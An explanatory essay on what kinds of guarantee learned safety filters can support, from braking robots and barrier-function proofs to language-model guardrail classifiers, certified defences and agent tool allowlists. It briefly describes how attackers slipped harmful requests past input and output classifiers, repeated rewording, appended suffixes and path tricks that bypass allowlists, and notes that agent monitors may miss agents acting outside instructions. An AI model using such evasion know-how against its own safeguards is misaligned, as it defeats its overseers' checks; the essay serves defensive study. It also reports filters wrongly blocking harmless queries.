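# What kind of guarantee a learned safety filter can honestly claim

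## Safety filters and the parts of a safety claim

A learned safety filter is a trained component that checks what an AI system is about to do or say, and blocks, changes or replaces it when it looks dangerous. Engineers have put these filters on drones, walking robots and cars, and AI companies use them with language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Whoever deploys a filter usually makes a claim about it, such as that no collision can occur, that the failure rate is below some number, or that testers attacked it at length and found no way through. These are different kinds of claims, and each holds only under certain assumptions. Press releases and regulatory filings that repeat the claim tend to leave those assumptions out.

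### Monitor, intervention rule, fallback

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of robotics methods, defines a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors an autonomous system while it runs and, when necessary, modifies its intended action to prevent a catastrophic failure. The review divides a filter into a monitor, an intervention rule and a fallback. The monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe, the intervention rule determines what happens to an action that fails the check, and the fallback is the behaviour that keeps the system safe when the proposed action would not.

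A small robot drives through a building for which it has no map. Several times a second, its task software proposes a command for the wheels. Before the command reaches the motors, the monitor calculates whether the robot, if it carried out the command and then braked, would stop within a fixed number of control steps and inside the floor area its sensors have already confirmed as free. If so, the intervention rule passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, it discards the command and uses the fallback, which is to brake.

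Hsu and colleagues prove that such a robot never leaves confirmed free space. The robot starts at rest, so braking works at the start. The monitor passes a command only if the robot will still be able to stop in time afterwards. When a later proposal fails this check, the robot brakes, and the previous check has already established that braking will keep it in confirmed free space. Newly discovered floor can only add to that space. The proof doesn't depend on how the task software picks its commands, so it holds even if the software is buggy, hostile or a neural network.

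The safety claim assumes that the robot knows its own position and speed exactly, that its brakes behave as the equations predict, that nothing else in the building moves, and that the sensors never mark an occupied patch as free. A wet floor or a passing child is enough to make one of these assumptions false.

*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes gentler filters, designed to make the smallest change to the command that still keeps the system safe. In its worked example, a motor balances a pendulum upright. A plain switching filter keeps the pendulum within its limits, but near the boundary the motor chatters as control switches back and forth between the two controllers.

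### Unsafe before anything has failed

A safety filter must act before a failure, and often well before it, because by the last moment it may be impossible to prevent. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a car on a bend whose steering angle, for a fraction of a second, does not match the curve. The car is still on the road and has broken no rule, but it may already have reached a position and speed from which no steering or braking can keep it on the road. A drone flying at a wall too fast to turn away is in the same situation.

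The standard definitions separate these cases. The failure set F contains every state that counts as a failure, such as a car being off the road. A safe set Ω contains no failure states (Ω ∩ F = ∅), and some policy π, a rule for choosing actions, keeps the system inside Ω forever. That is, for every state x in Ω, the next state f(x, π(x), d) is also in Ω, whatever disturbance d (wind, worn tyres, modelling error) occurs within a stated range D. The largest such set is the maximal safe set. The car on the bend is outside both F and the maximal safe set because it has not failed yet but will if the disturbances are bad enough.

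Finding some safe set is easy. In a static building, for example, the set of all positions in which a robot stands still and touches nothing is safe, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return a robot that never moves. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. The smaller a filter's safe set, the more often the filter interferes with harmless actions.

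The maximal safe set lets a filter interfere least, and engineers can compute it numerically for simple systems by working backwards from the failure set over a grid of states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A walking robot has far more, which is a large part of why people train filters instead of deriving them.

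### What learning takes away

The monitor, the fallback or both can be learned. A learned monitor is typically a neural network that predicts from the state and the proposed action whether a failure will follow. A learned fallback is a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to avoid failure.

The braking robot's guarantee depended on the fact that, at every state, if the monitor passed an action, the fallback would still work afterwards. A trained network only approximates that implication. Training reduces the average error on the examples, but even when that average is very low, the network can still wrongly pass an action at some state. One wrong pass invalidates the guarantee, because the next step relies on the fallback being available. Hsu and colleagues write that filters built on neural network critics, their term for learned monitors of this type, "come with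 no guarantees", however useful they prove in practice.

Some of the guarantee can be recovered. Statistical theory gives a probabilistic guarantee if the training environments and the deployment conditions come from the same distribution. Alternatively, the designer can train the fallback but keep the monitor as a calculation. At each step, the filter simulates the learned fallback forward under the whole range of disturbances, and passes an action only if every simulated future ends in a known safe set. A poorly trained fallback then makes the robot brake too often, but the safety proof still holds. What a developer can claim therefore depends on which part is learned, and on whether that part is checked at run time or a property of the network has been proved beforehand.

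Hand-derived filters should not get too much credit in this comparison, because they too rely on a model that may not match the real system. All the methods that Wabersich and colleagues survey need a mathematical model of how the system evolves, and building and verifying that model is among the most time-consuming design tasks. Learning adds a second way for the mathematics to differ from the real system.

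### The same parts around a language model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes two monitors, both trained language models. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around them. Attackers scattered fragments of a harmful question through a piece of computer code, where the input classifier missed it, or had the model answer in code words that looked innocent to the output classifier, which never saw the prompt. The paper replaces the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as it appears, together with the prompt. To save computation, a lightweight first classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth in one version, to a more accurate one.

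The intervention rule here is a threshold on a score. In their first tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They based the threshold on how many refusals were tolerable, whereas the braking robot's line between pass and stop came from the equations of motion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for one of the company's models, describes a similar two-tier arrangement, in which a fast topical classifier passes biological and cybersecurity content to a "safety reasoner" that can block the response. A separate monitor checks agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, for signs of acting outside the user's instructions. It can pause or end the session, but OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour and that harmful actions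 can occur before it intervenes. The robot's filter stood between the proposal and the motors, but this monitor runs in parallel with the agent's work, so even a perfect detector of this type could not support a claim that no harmful action ever occurs.

The usual fallback is a refusal, but some systems use others. When a biology classifier fires on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This fallback is safe only to the extent that the weaker model cannot give dangerous help, and somebody has to test that assumption. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the system blocks attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning outright, without switching models, and that API customers get no automatic switching unless they configure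 it. The same monitor can therefore be paired with different fallbacks.

Whether refusal is safe depends on what happens when the system does nothing. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) centres its case for applying the robotics framework to language models on this point. If a model steers a car towards an obstacle and then declines to answer, its refusal causes the crash. Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or a shopping cart over budget, and measure how far each state is from it. For the cart, the distance is the budget minus the total. A state's value is the smallest distance from failure that the system will reach if it acts as well as possible from then on. States with a value of zero or more make up the safe set. The agent sees only text about the true state, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language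 model to estimate the value from that text and to supply the recovery action.

The trained model, driving a simulated vehicle on its own, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of trajectories and failed in 18.8%. A comparison system with direct access to the simulator's true state reached it safely in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. In the shopping test, the trained model and GPT-4o, a much larger general model with no special training, each kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting conditions. A rival filter, modelled on the widely used classifier Llama Guard, could only stop. It had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, an option a real car at speed doesn't have, but the share of trips that reached the goal was no better than with no filter.

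Pandya and colleagues apply concepts from robotics to language models. The concepts fit well, but the guarantee does not transfer. Their results are observations in simulators, for a fixed definition of failure, and eight shopping carts are a very small sample.

### What a complete claim contains

A claim about a filter is complete when it specifies the failure, the cases covered, the unit of counting, the kind of claim, the numbers and the assumptions. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes close to a model example. Its filter sits between a language-model agent and the software tools the agent calls. The failure is the execution of a harmful, irreversible call, such as deleting a database. The cases are tasks from a given starting state, carried out by any agent that executes only actions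 on the filter's permitted list. The unit is one task of at most T executed calls. The claim is PAC-style ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that it bounds the failure rate with a stated confidence over the random sample behind it. The numbers are ε, an upper bound on the probability of failure, and δ, an upper bound on the chance that an unlucky sample has made the first bound wrong.

The list of assumptions is longer. A handful of yes-or-no facts about the situation must capture everything that affects what happens next. The engineers must have listed every possible result of each call, though they don't need to know how likely each one is. The tools must respond in the same way whichever model issues the call. And an action named HALT, which hands control to a human, must always be available and safe, so the agent can never be in the position of the car on the bend. This last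 assumption is plausible for many file operations but false for an agent halfway through a transfer that is harmless only after a second step.

Most public statements leave out parts of a safety claim. Anthropic reported that its revised biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by "about 85%" in testing. That figure is useful to users who were annoyed by the fallbacks, but readers can't calculate how many remain without the earlier rate. A fall in interventions also doesn't show how much harm the classifier misses.

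A figure can change a great deal depending on the cases it covers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic knowledge. Neither this rate nor the refusal rate in everyday conversations should be used to estimate the other.

The unit a safety claim is measured over matters as much as the cases it covers. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful workflow, so the company assesses cyber risk at the level of the operation or campaign. A filter could judge every request correctly and still have a poor record against campaigns.

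### Four kinds of claim about one filter

Suppose a company sells a delivery robot that has a trained monitor and uses its brakes as the fallback. The table gives four claims the company might make about the robot, with invented figures.

| Kind | The claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | No one-hour run that starts at rest in mapped free space, at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, ends in a collision. | A proof for every state in that set, plus limits on braking distance and sensor error that hold without exception. |
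| Probabilistic | The probability of a collision in a one-hour run is at most 1 in 100,000. | A calculation from an assumed distribution of braking distances and sensor errors. |
| PAC-style | With 99% confidence, at most 1 one-hour run in 1,000 ends in a collision. | 4,603 test runs without a collision, sampled independently from the same distribution as future runs. |
| Empirical | The robot completed 4,603 one-hour test runs in one warehouse without a collision. | Accurate records and a reliable way of recognising a collision. |

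The PAC-style and empirical claims cite the same number of clean runs, and a short formula turns that number into the bound of 1 in 1,000. The claims differ in how the company picked the runs. If engineers chose routes they found interesting, or stopped testing when the results looked good, the formula does not apply and the company can make only the empirical claim. That claim is still true and may be valuable, but no theorem extends it to the next warehouse. OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment results for Astra after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

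If a deterministic safety claim is sound, a collision proves that one of its assumptions was false. Under a probabilistic claim, a collision can occur even when every assumption holds, because the claim allows for a few collisions. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. They are more wary of using them for cars, because the events that matter most are often so rare that they barely affect a statistical assessment.

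One filter can support more than one kind of safety claim. Baheri and Wei give a PAC-style certificate for their filter and also report an experiment with seven controllers, six of them built on openly available language models, in which the filtered controllers had no unsafe outcomes over 1,050 episodes. The certificate extends to untested agents as long as its assumptions hold. The experimental result is limited to the seven controllers they ran, but it doesn't depend on those assumptions.

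### Rates, samples and confidence

The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful cases that a filter lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it intervenes. These rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other, and a filter can be very good on one and poor on the other. In the driving tests of Pandya and colleagues, the trained monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of the actions from which a good driver could have recovered, but it let through 44% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover.

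Moving a given classifier's threshold lowers either its false-alarm rate or its miss rate and raises the other, whereas better training can lower both. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and accepted the false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model.

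Every estimate of these rates comes from a sample, and the mathematics assumes independent sampling, which means that each case comes from the same distribution and no case carries information about another. An engineer learns much less from a thousand test runs in one corridor on one afternoon, which share the same floor, light and battery, than from a thousand runs on separate days in separate buildings.

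Exchangeability is a weaker condition. It requires only that shuffling the test cases and the deployment cases together would not change their joint distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent. An ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely, but before the deal, each position has the same chance of holding an ace. Both conditions fail if the world changes after the test, or if users reword whatever the filter blocks.

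The probability of failure and the confidence in a bound are easy to confuse because both can be written as percentages. In the delivery robot's PAC-style claim, "1 run in 1,000" limits how often the robot fails, while the 99% describes how reliably the procedure gives a true bound across different samples of runs. If a hundred teams each drew a fresh set of runs and applied the same procedure, we would expect at most about one to publish a false bound, because its sample happened to contain unusually few failures. That team would have no sign that its bound was false. More test runs can tighten the bound or raise the confidence, but they don't make the robot safer.

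### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 is seriously harmful. Its filter misses 1% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works for any service.

The filter stops 99 of the 100 harmful requests each day, so it misses about 365 a year. It also blocks about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests each day, so roughly 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

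Four claims are now true of this filter: it is 99% effective against harmful requests, it misses one harmful request per 10 million requests received, it lets a seriously harmful request through every day, and it is right about 99.9% of requests. The last claim sounds the best but is the least informative, because a filter that never blocked anything would be right about 99.999% of requests. A developer who publishes only the first figure is telling the truth, but a reader who wants to know what will happen this year also needs the volume of requests and the share that are harmful. That share is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If it were 1 in 10,000, the filter would miss ten harmful requests a day, and the number of wrongful blocks would hardly change.

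The count of one miss a day also assumes that each request comes from a different person who tries only once. Someone who rewords a blocked request 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A filter that stops 99% of these attempts therefore still fails against most users who are this persistent.

Reported false-alarm figures need the same treatment. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that its filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for their later system on live traffic. If those rates held at 10 million requests a day, they would mean 38,000 and 5,000 interventions a day, respectively, some presumably justified.

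### "Absolute safety" and the operating domain

A guarantee, as Hsu and colleagues use the word, establishes the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. People who distrust guarantees often object that they promise absolute safety, which no engineer can deliver, but Hsu and colleagues call this a fundamental misinterpretation. The car industry's term for such conditions is the operational design domain, which may include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain traffic. For filters in general, we can use the shorter term operating domain. The proof for the braking robot is complete, but it applies only within the robot's operating domain, a building in which nothing moves.

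Language-model filters also have operating domains, though developers rarely use the phrase. OpenAI does not run its misalignment monitor on Astra in one of its programming interfaces. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. The claim "OpenAI monitors Astra for misalignment" is therefore accurate for all but one of the products, and customers can't tell whether it covers an application unless they know which interface the application uses.

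The reply to the objection works, but it makes the safety claim depend on how the domain is defined, and a domain can be defined badly. It can be so narrow that the system often operates outside it in real use. If it is defined statistically, a system can fail every time in some rare condition and still count as safe on average. Hsu and colleagues suggest that this problem may be behind the regulatory investigations of some automated driving systems.

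Attackers make the problem worse for language models than for cars. Some chatbot users deliberately search for inputs that the filter misses, whereas a hazard such as fog isn't chosen to defeat a car's sensors. A domain of "ordinary traffic" leaves out most of what these users will send. If the developer means the claim to cover them, the domain has to include them explicitly and specify their access, number of attempts and tools.

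## Proving that a filter holds for every input in a defined set

A deterministic claim covers every case in a defined set. The set is usually infinite, because a robot's position and speed can take any value in a range, so a developer can't prove the claim by testing each case. The proof for the braking robot only had to cover a single step, showing that each command the monitor passes leaves the robot able to brake. With barrier functions, a developer can make the same argument for many other machines and check it by computer.

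### The barrier condition

A barrier function h gives every state x a number, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative everywhere else, including at every failure state. For the braking robot, h could be the distance to the edge of the confirmed floor minus the distance the robot needs to stop. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, start from a condition for systems that move in discrete time steps. In a simple form, it reads

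h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x), with 0 < γ < 1,

where u is the command, f(x, u) is the next state and γ is a constant that the designer chooses. At every state in the safe set, at least one command within the machine's limits must satisfy the condition. The filter passes a proposed command that satisfies it and otherwise substitutes one that does.

Suppose the system starts at a state x₀ with h(x₀) ≥ 0. After one step, h(x₁) is at least (1 − γ) · h(x₀), which can't be negative because neither factor is. The system is therefore still in the safe set, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. After t steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵗ · h(x₀), which shrinks towards zero but never drops below it. With γ = 0.2 and a starting value of 1, h is at least 0.8 after one step and 0.64 after two. The system can approach the boundary, but it can lose at most a fifth of its remaining margin at each step.

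The argument reduces a claim about all future time to a claim about one step, but that claim has to hold for every state in the safe set. If some state has no command that satisfies the condition, the system may reach that state, and the proof fails. If wind or worn tyres can affect the next state, the inequality has to hold for every disturbance in the stated range. The proof also assumes that f, the engineers' model of the machine, is accurate.

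### When a network supplies the barrier

For a simple machine, an engineer can write h as a formula and prove the condition with algebra. Many machines have no convenient formula, so researchers train a neural network to serve as h. The step-by-step argument still works, but someone now has to prove each of its premises for a whole region of states:

- Every failure state has a negative value.
- From every state with a value of zero or more, some available command satisfies the one-step condition.
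- Every state in which the operator may start the system has a value of zero or more.

Without the requirement on starting states, the claim could hold for an empty safe set. For example, a network that outputs −1 everywhere meets the other two requirements, but no state is in its safe set. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithm can return an empty set.

Training doesn't supply these proofs. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) warn in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that a network that meets the conditions at every training state offers only statistical evidence that it meets them elsewhere. In one of their examples, a network learns a barrier from 100,000 sampled states for a satellite that must stay near another without hitting it. The satellite's state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity, so the sample has only about as many points as a grid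 with seven values per variable.

A solver can search for the states that training missed. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 states of a two-variable system, then used a solver called dReal to search the whole region for violations. dReal found one, because the network had put part of the starting region outside the safe set and a corner of the unsafe region on the wrong side of its boundary. The researchers added 20 states near the counterexample and retrained the network, and dReal then proved that no counterexample existed. For another two-variable system, they needed seven rounds.

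Their proof holds only for the condition they checked, which was looser than the one above because it let the barrier value move slightly the wrong way for one step if it recovered by the next. When they tested the same network against the ordinary condition, the solver found a violation. The proof also concerns a model they fitted to one short, noise-free run of the system, so it applies to a real machine only if that model is right.

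### Bounding a network over a region

Solvers that use the exact equations slow down quickly as networks grow. The demonstrations that Dawson and colleagues cited in 2022 used networks of 16 and 30 neurons. Many newer tools compute bounds instead. Given a range for each input, they calculate a range certain to contain the output.

Suppose a toy network computes y = 0.7 + max(0, x) − x for x between −1 and 1, and safety requires y to be positive. The term max(0, x) is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so y is at least −0.3. This bound is too loose to show whether y is always positive, because it combines the smallest values of the two terms, and no single x produces both.

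A procedure called branch and bound splits the range and computes a bound on each part. For x from −1 to 0, the bound is 0.7, so y is positive there. For x from 0 to 1, it is still −0.3, so the tool splits that half again and gets a bound of 0.2 on each piece. The three pieces cover the whole range, so y is positive for every x in it, including values that nobody tested. Better tools use sloping lines as bounds instead of constants. The lines account for the same x appearing in both terms, so the tools need fewer splits.

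Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to continuous-time barriers in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They had to bound the network's slope as well as its value, because the condition here depends on how fast h changes. For one network with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took more than ten minutes. Their largest network, with 512 neurons in three layers, took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The number of neurons did not determine the running time, since another network with two layers of 64 took 36 minutes and about three million regions. The regions have to be smallest where the condition only just holds.

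An annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives a wider view of what verification tools attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen. The 2026 problems include neural certificates for control systems, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing, so a network's inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has verified it. Some of the questions about the large classifier concern a change to a single pixel, a much smaller region than a robot's whole range of states.

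The networks closest to language models in that set are vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers used fewer layers and attention heads because full-sized transformers are hard to verify. A filter built on a language model with eight billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger.

"Verified" can also mean different things for different tools. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, can report that a property holds based on sampled outputs, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Another entrant, NNV, has a mode for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every operation, so Ladner and colleagues caution that cases extremely close to a boundary can end up on the other side depending on the details of the software. An auditor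 should ask which tool and mode produced a result, and whether the proof accounts for rounding.

### Checking a grid and filling the gaps

The Lipschitz argument proves that a condition holds across a whole region from checks at separate points. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Here, the function is the margin by which the barrier condition holds. If L is 5 and the margin is 0.1 at the centre of a cell, the margin can fall by at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 within a distance of 0.02. It can't become negative within that distance, so one evaluation covers the whole cell if every point in it is within 0.02 of the centre.

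A cell with a radius of 0.02 is 0.04 wide, so 25 of them cover a variable that runs from 0 to 1. Two variables need 25² = 625 cells, and six need 25⁶, or about 244 million. At a million checks per second, checking every cell would take about four minutes for six variables and about 1,900 years for twelve.

These counts measure distance by the largest difference in any one variable. If L refers to ordinary straight-line distance, the corners of a six-dimensional cell lie too far from its centre, so the cells have to shrink and the count rises to about 57 billion. If every point had a larger margin of 0.2, the cells could be twice as wide, and six variables would need only 13 points each, or about 4.8 million in all. A developer who plans to use this proof therefore has good reason to train the network for a large margin.

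L must be a true upper limit. The steepest slope engineers have observed is only a lower limit on L, because a steeper stretch may lie between their samples. If the true constant in the example were 6, the margin could fall to −0.02 inside a cell, and the proof would no longer establish that the barrier is sound, even though it might be.

Strong and colleagues use a Lipschitz argument to build a barrier from data, without equations for the system's motion. They record single steps of the system, join the sampled states into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and make the barrier linear on each one. At every corner, the barrier condition must hold with an allowance of b · L · c, where b limits the barrier's slope, L is the Lipschitz constant of the system and c is the size of the triangle. This allowance ensures that the condition also holds between the corners. Triangles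 need to be small only where the condition is tight, so the method needs much less data than a uniform grid.

Their guarantee is deterministic even if they choose the sampled states at random. Each recorded step is a fact about one state, and L extends it to the neighbouring states, so the argument doesn't rely on probability. Other methods use random samples to bound a failure rate, and those do carry a confidence level. The weak point is again L, which Strong and colleagues assume is known. They defend this assumption by citing methods that estimate L from data, but a guarantee that relies on such an estimate is only as certain as the estimate. The demonstrations are also small, with two state variables each.

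Developers who can't complete a proof sometimes deploy the learned barrier anyway, with a monitor that checks the barrier condition as the system runs. Dawson and colleagues suggest switching to a fail-safe mode at the first violation. This is sensible, but a deterministic claim would still need the proof that the barrier was supposed to provide, showing that the fail-safe mode works from wherever the violation happens.

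### Guardrail classifiers and their activations

A robot's state is a short list of numbers, and failure is a region of their possible values. Nobody has a similarly exact description of the set of harmful prompts. Changes that preserve meaning are also harder to define for text than for images, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a tiny change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same.

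In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to get around this problem by analysing the filter's internal workings. They studied guardrail classifiers, which score text as harmful or harmless. Such a classifier turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Its final layer multiplies each number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b to get a total z, and squashes z into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

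Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the activations of known harmful prompts and asked whether the final layer would flag every point in a box. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in dimension i, the lowest total anywhere inside it is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The worst case is the lower end of the range where a weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. Together, these choices give the corner of the box with the lowest total. Squashing preserves order, so if that corner scores above τ, every point in the box does. For example, with weights 2 and −1, b = 0, a first coordinate from 0.5 to 1 and a second from 0 to 0.8, the worst corner is (0.5, 0.8). The total there is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the score is about 0.55, so the box passes with a threshold of 0.5 but fails with 0.6. The calculation is exact and takes a single pass through the weights, even for a very large model.

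The researchers trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the boxes from 10,000 toxic examples in the ToxiGen dataset. They tested each classifier with one large box and also with several smaller boxes around clusters of similar activations. At both thresholds they tested, every configuration contained a counterexample, a point that the final layer would score as harmless.

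Some of the 10,000 toxic examples themselves received very low scores, down to 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, which makes this result less surprising. A single box drawn around all the examples includes the ones the classifier gets wrong, so it was bound to fail. Kezins and colleagues reasonably cite the low scores as evidence that the counterexamples reflect real mistakes. But running the classifier on the examples would have revealed the same errors, so the proof technique would have added more if a box had passed.

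Even then, the certificate might have covered little, because Llama's box, built from 9,900 toxic examples, contained only 23% of 100 new ones. Smaller boxes raised this to 28% at best. Llama was the hardest of the three classifiers to prove anything formal about, although it was the most accurate on the test prompts.

Their separate probabilistic certificates fit a Gaussian mixture, a blend of bell-shaped distributions, to the toxic activations and calculate how much of the mixture the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the certified rates were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These are probabilities under a fitted distribution, and the fit looks doubtful. At the same thresholds, the classifiers caught 85, 100 and 86 of 100 toxic test prompts. BERT's certified rate rose to 100% at a much lower threshold, but its classifier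 then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

These results are about boxes of activations, not all the prompts in some set. Prompts are separate strings, and each one maps to a single point among the activations, so most of a box may correspond to no prompt. A counterexample in the box may be a point that no user can reach, and Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn it back into text. A newly worded harmful prompt may also land outside every box, where a certificate would not apply. The proof covers only the final layer, not the billions of parameters that determine where a prompt lands, and an attacker who rewords a request is exploiting those parameters.

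### Certificates for altered prompts

Other methods provide guarantees about prompts directly, usually by limiting what an attacker may change. Erase-and-check is the simplest. Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful prompt to confuse the filter. The defender runs the filter on the full text and on the versions with the last 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of those 21 versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, it will also block the prompt with any suffix of up to 20 tokens.

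The proof is deterministic if the filter always gives the same answer to the same text, but it covers only harmful prompts that the filter catches without the suffix. A developer who reports that the method "certifiably blocks 95% of harmful prompts" has measured the 95% on a sample, so that figure needs a confidence level, even though the proof for each prompt does not.

The computation required depends heavily on the permitted attack. If the attacker may insert up to five tokens anywhere and the resulting text is 100 tokens long, the defender has about 79 million versions to check. False alarms also rise, because a harmless prompt has to pass in every shortened form. For example, the filter may flag the first five words of "How do I kill a process on Linux?" even though the full question is an ordinary one about computing.

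Randomized smoothing, which became popular as a defence for image classifiers, classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. In one version for text, each copy keeps ten random words of a 100-word prompt and hides the rest. If an attacker replaces three words, the change affects only the copies that keep at least one of them, which is about 27% of all copies. If the classifier calls 85% of the original prompt's copies harmful, at least 57% must still count as harmful after the change, so the majority vote is still "harmful" whatever the three new words are.

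There are about 17 trillion possible copies, so nobody computes the 85% exactly. If 850 of 1,000 random copies are voted harmful, we can say with 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least about 81%. That is still enough to withstand the loss of 27 points, but there is up to a 1 in 1,000 chance that the certificate relies on a false bound. A service that issued ten million such certificates a day could expect up to 10,000 to rely on false bounds. Reports of a "certified" radius or number of word changes often leave out this confidence level. Kezins and colleagues also raise the practical objection that developers have to retrain the classifier to handle noisy inputs.

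### Bounding off-topic replies

Domain certification places no limit on the prompt. It suits a chatbot with a narrow job, such as answering tax questions, and it uses a second, smaller language model trained only on text about that subject. The chatbot drafts a reply y of N tokens to a prompt x. The system releases the draft only if

P(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where P(y | x) is the chatbot's probability of writing that reply, G(y) is the small model's probability of writing it without seeing any prompt, and k sets how much disagreement the developer tolerates. If the draft fails, the system tries again, up to T times in all, and then refuses.

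On each attempt, the system can release y only if the chatbot's probability of writing it is below the limit. The chance of releasing y is therefore at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise it. For example, if a 50-token soup recipe has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ under the tax model, with k = 2 and one attempt, the chance that the system releases that exact recipe is at most 2⁻³⁰⁰.

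The bound applies to each particular reply, but it is easy to misread as a bound on the chance of getting any off-topic reply at all. There are an enormous number of possible soup recipes, and their tiny probabilities may add up to something substantial. To bound the overall chance, the developer would have to bound the tax model's total probability of going off topic and multiply that by 2¹⁰⁰ in this example. The result would usually be above 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

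The certificate for a single reply doesn't depend on a confidence level, because both models compute their probabilities exactly, apart from rounding. If the developer checks a sample of off-topic replies and then quotes one figure for all of them, that figure does depend on a confidence level. The method also doesn't address harmful replies within the permitted domain, such as advice on hiding income from the tax authorities.

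### Permission limits and allowlists

The strongest deterministic claims about AI agents are often about their untrained parts. Suppose a travel agent built on a language model is allowed to call only two tools, one to search for flights and one to hold a seat for 24 hours. A short program checks the name of every requested tool against this allowlist and rejects any that isn't on it. The developer can then claim that the agent never executes a tool outside the list, whatever the prompt or model, even if an attacker fully controls the model. This claim holds for the same reason that the braking robot's proof held for any task software.

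This proof is easy because the property is exact. A tool's name is either on the list or not, whereas a classifier has to judge whether a request is harmful. The program is also short enough for a reviewer to read in full, and its correctness doesn't depend on predicting what the model will write.

There are only three assumptions, but they fail in practice. First, every call has to go through the check. An agent that can run arbitrary code, or that holds a password valid elsewhere, may be able to bypass it. Second, the check and the tool have to interpret a request the same way. A rule that permits any file whose path begins with "/reports/" will pass "/reports/../payroll", which many systems interpret as a file outside that folder. Third, the permitted tools have to be as limited as the developer believes. An agent that may only read files and send email can still email a confidential file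 to a stranger.

Permission limits work in a similar way, but the service the agent uses enforces them. If an agent's database account can only read, the database will refuse a deletion. The wording of the limit also matters. A cap of $50 per payment allows a hundred payments of $50, so a developer who wants to claim that the agent can't lose more than $200 in a day needs the payment service to enforce a daily total.

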